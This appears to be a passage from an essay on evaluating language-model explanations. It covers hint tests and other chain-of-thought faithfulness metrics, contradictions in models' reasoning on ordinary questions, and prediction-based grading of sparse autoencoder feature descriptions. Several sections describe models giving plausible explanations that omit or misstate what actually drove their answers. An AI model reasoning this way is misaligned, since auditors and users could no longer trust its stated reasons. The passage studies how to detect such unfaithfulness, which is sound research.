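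A hint test also grades the model's explanation as an answer to a contrastive question that the model was not asked. The researcher compares two prompts that differ only in the hint, so the right answer to "Why B here and not C, as before?" must include the hint. The model sees only one of the prompts and explains why it chose B. An auditor who wants to detect outside influences can still require every explanation to mention them, but that requirement comes from the auditor's purpose and should appear in the task definition.

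Zaman and Srivastava also applied other tests to explanations that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, they counted the chain of thought as faithful because it had contributed to the answer. By this test, more than 20% of the explanations were faithful in many settings, and up to 60% in one. But contributing to the answer is a weaker property than accuracy, so an explanation that gives a false reason could still pass.

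In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) give a further reason not to use one metric to overrule another. They built tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have taken, and used them to label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models as faithful or not. Most existing metrics did little better than chance at reproducing the labels. The best reached 0.70 for whole chains of thought, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such labels are tied to the tasks that produced them, as with planted features in images.

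Unfaithful explanations also occur without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and something other than the rivers' lengths may be driving the answers. This method can detect a bad explanation, but it can't identify what drove the answers.

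### Predicting when a feature is active

Some written explanations describe one part of a model instead of one of its answers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal activity using only a few features at a time from a very large set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable kind of text, and researchers use language models to describe them. A good description should let a reader predict which texts activate the feature, much as people in forward simulation predict a model's output.

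Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues such features, gives two descriptions for one of them. One describes information about Italian athletes and the other describes Italian-language words or phrases. Suppose the feature in fact responds to the Italian language. A reader with each description could then make these predictions:

| Text | Active? | Prediction from "athletes" | Prediction from "language" |
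|---|---|---|---|
| Italian report on a cyclist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Italian recipe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Italian contract | Yes | No | Yes |
| English report on an Italian footballer | No | Yes | No |
| French recipe | No | No | No |
| English weather report | No | No | No |

The "athletes" description gets three of six right, the same as guessing, and the "language" description gets all six, so nobody has to judge which one reads better. The test needs good near misses to tell the descriptions apart, because both would have scored 100% if the task setter had used only Italian sports reports and English weather reports. According to the website, the real feature is active on about 12.5% of tokens (words or pieces of words). That seems far too much for Italian athletes and perhaps for Italian in general, so both descriptions may be incomplete.

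EXPLAINITA, a competition on describing the features of an Italian language model, used both a reference text and prediction.

| | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Words that activate a feature, with their context | A description of a feature and a set of texts |
| Task | Write a description | Decide whether each text activates the feature |
| Score | BERTScore against a human-written description | Accuracy over the individual texts |
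| Baseline | Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt and no extra training | The same model, used as a reader |

Bondielli (2025) lists evaluation without human reference labels as one of the challenges in his call for participation. Subtask 1 does not meet this challenge because its score requires a human-written description. That score could differ for "Italian-language words" and "text in Italian" even though they lead to identical predictions. Subtask 2 grades the reader of a description rather than the description itself. A task setter could grade descriptions by keeping the reader fixed and comparing its accuracy with different descriptions of the same feature.

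The organisers of EXPLAINITA planned to publish a leaderboard, but no results appear to have come out. The competition was planned for EVALITA, a regular evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. Cutugno, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *EVALITA 2026*, describe the ten tasks at the final workshop, which do not include EXPLAINITA. They mention that the organisers of an eleventh, unnamed task withdrew.

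Prediction scores are also becoming training targets. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use feature activations as a reward to train SAEExplainer, a system that writes descriptions, and report better results than earlier methods on most measures. As with deletion scores, a high grade is weaker evidence once a system has been trained on such scores, so the grader needs texts and near misses that were not used to train the system. Even a description that perfectly predicted when a feature is active would not show how the feature affects the model's output.

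### How much the grader still has to judge

| Expected explanation | Decision left to the grader | Choices the task setter makes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reference text | None, since a program calculates the similarity | What the reference says, its wording and the similarity score |
| Rubric | Whether the text makes each required point | The points and the evidence for them |
| Planted hint | Whether the text acknowledges the hint | The hint, the text to grade and the meaning of "acknowledges" |
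| Prediction | None, once a fixed reader has made the predictions | The texts and the reader |

Grading an explanation by its similarity to a reference text requires as little judgment from the grader as a prediction test does. But the grades are less trustworthy, because they come from comparing two pieces of writing rather than comparing a reader's answers with what the feature actually did. I would therefore use a prediction test wherever the explanation implies something that a program can record. For example, an explanation of a refused loan often implies which changes to the application would reverse the decision.

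Rubrics and hint tests suit explanations that don't lead to such clear predictions, and both work better when each question to the grader covers only one thing. In the hint test, the task setter could ask two questions: whether the text mentions the professor, and whether it says that the professor's opinion affected the answer. Most of the 883 disputed explanations would probably then get a "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second, and readers could see which question the published percentage is based on.
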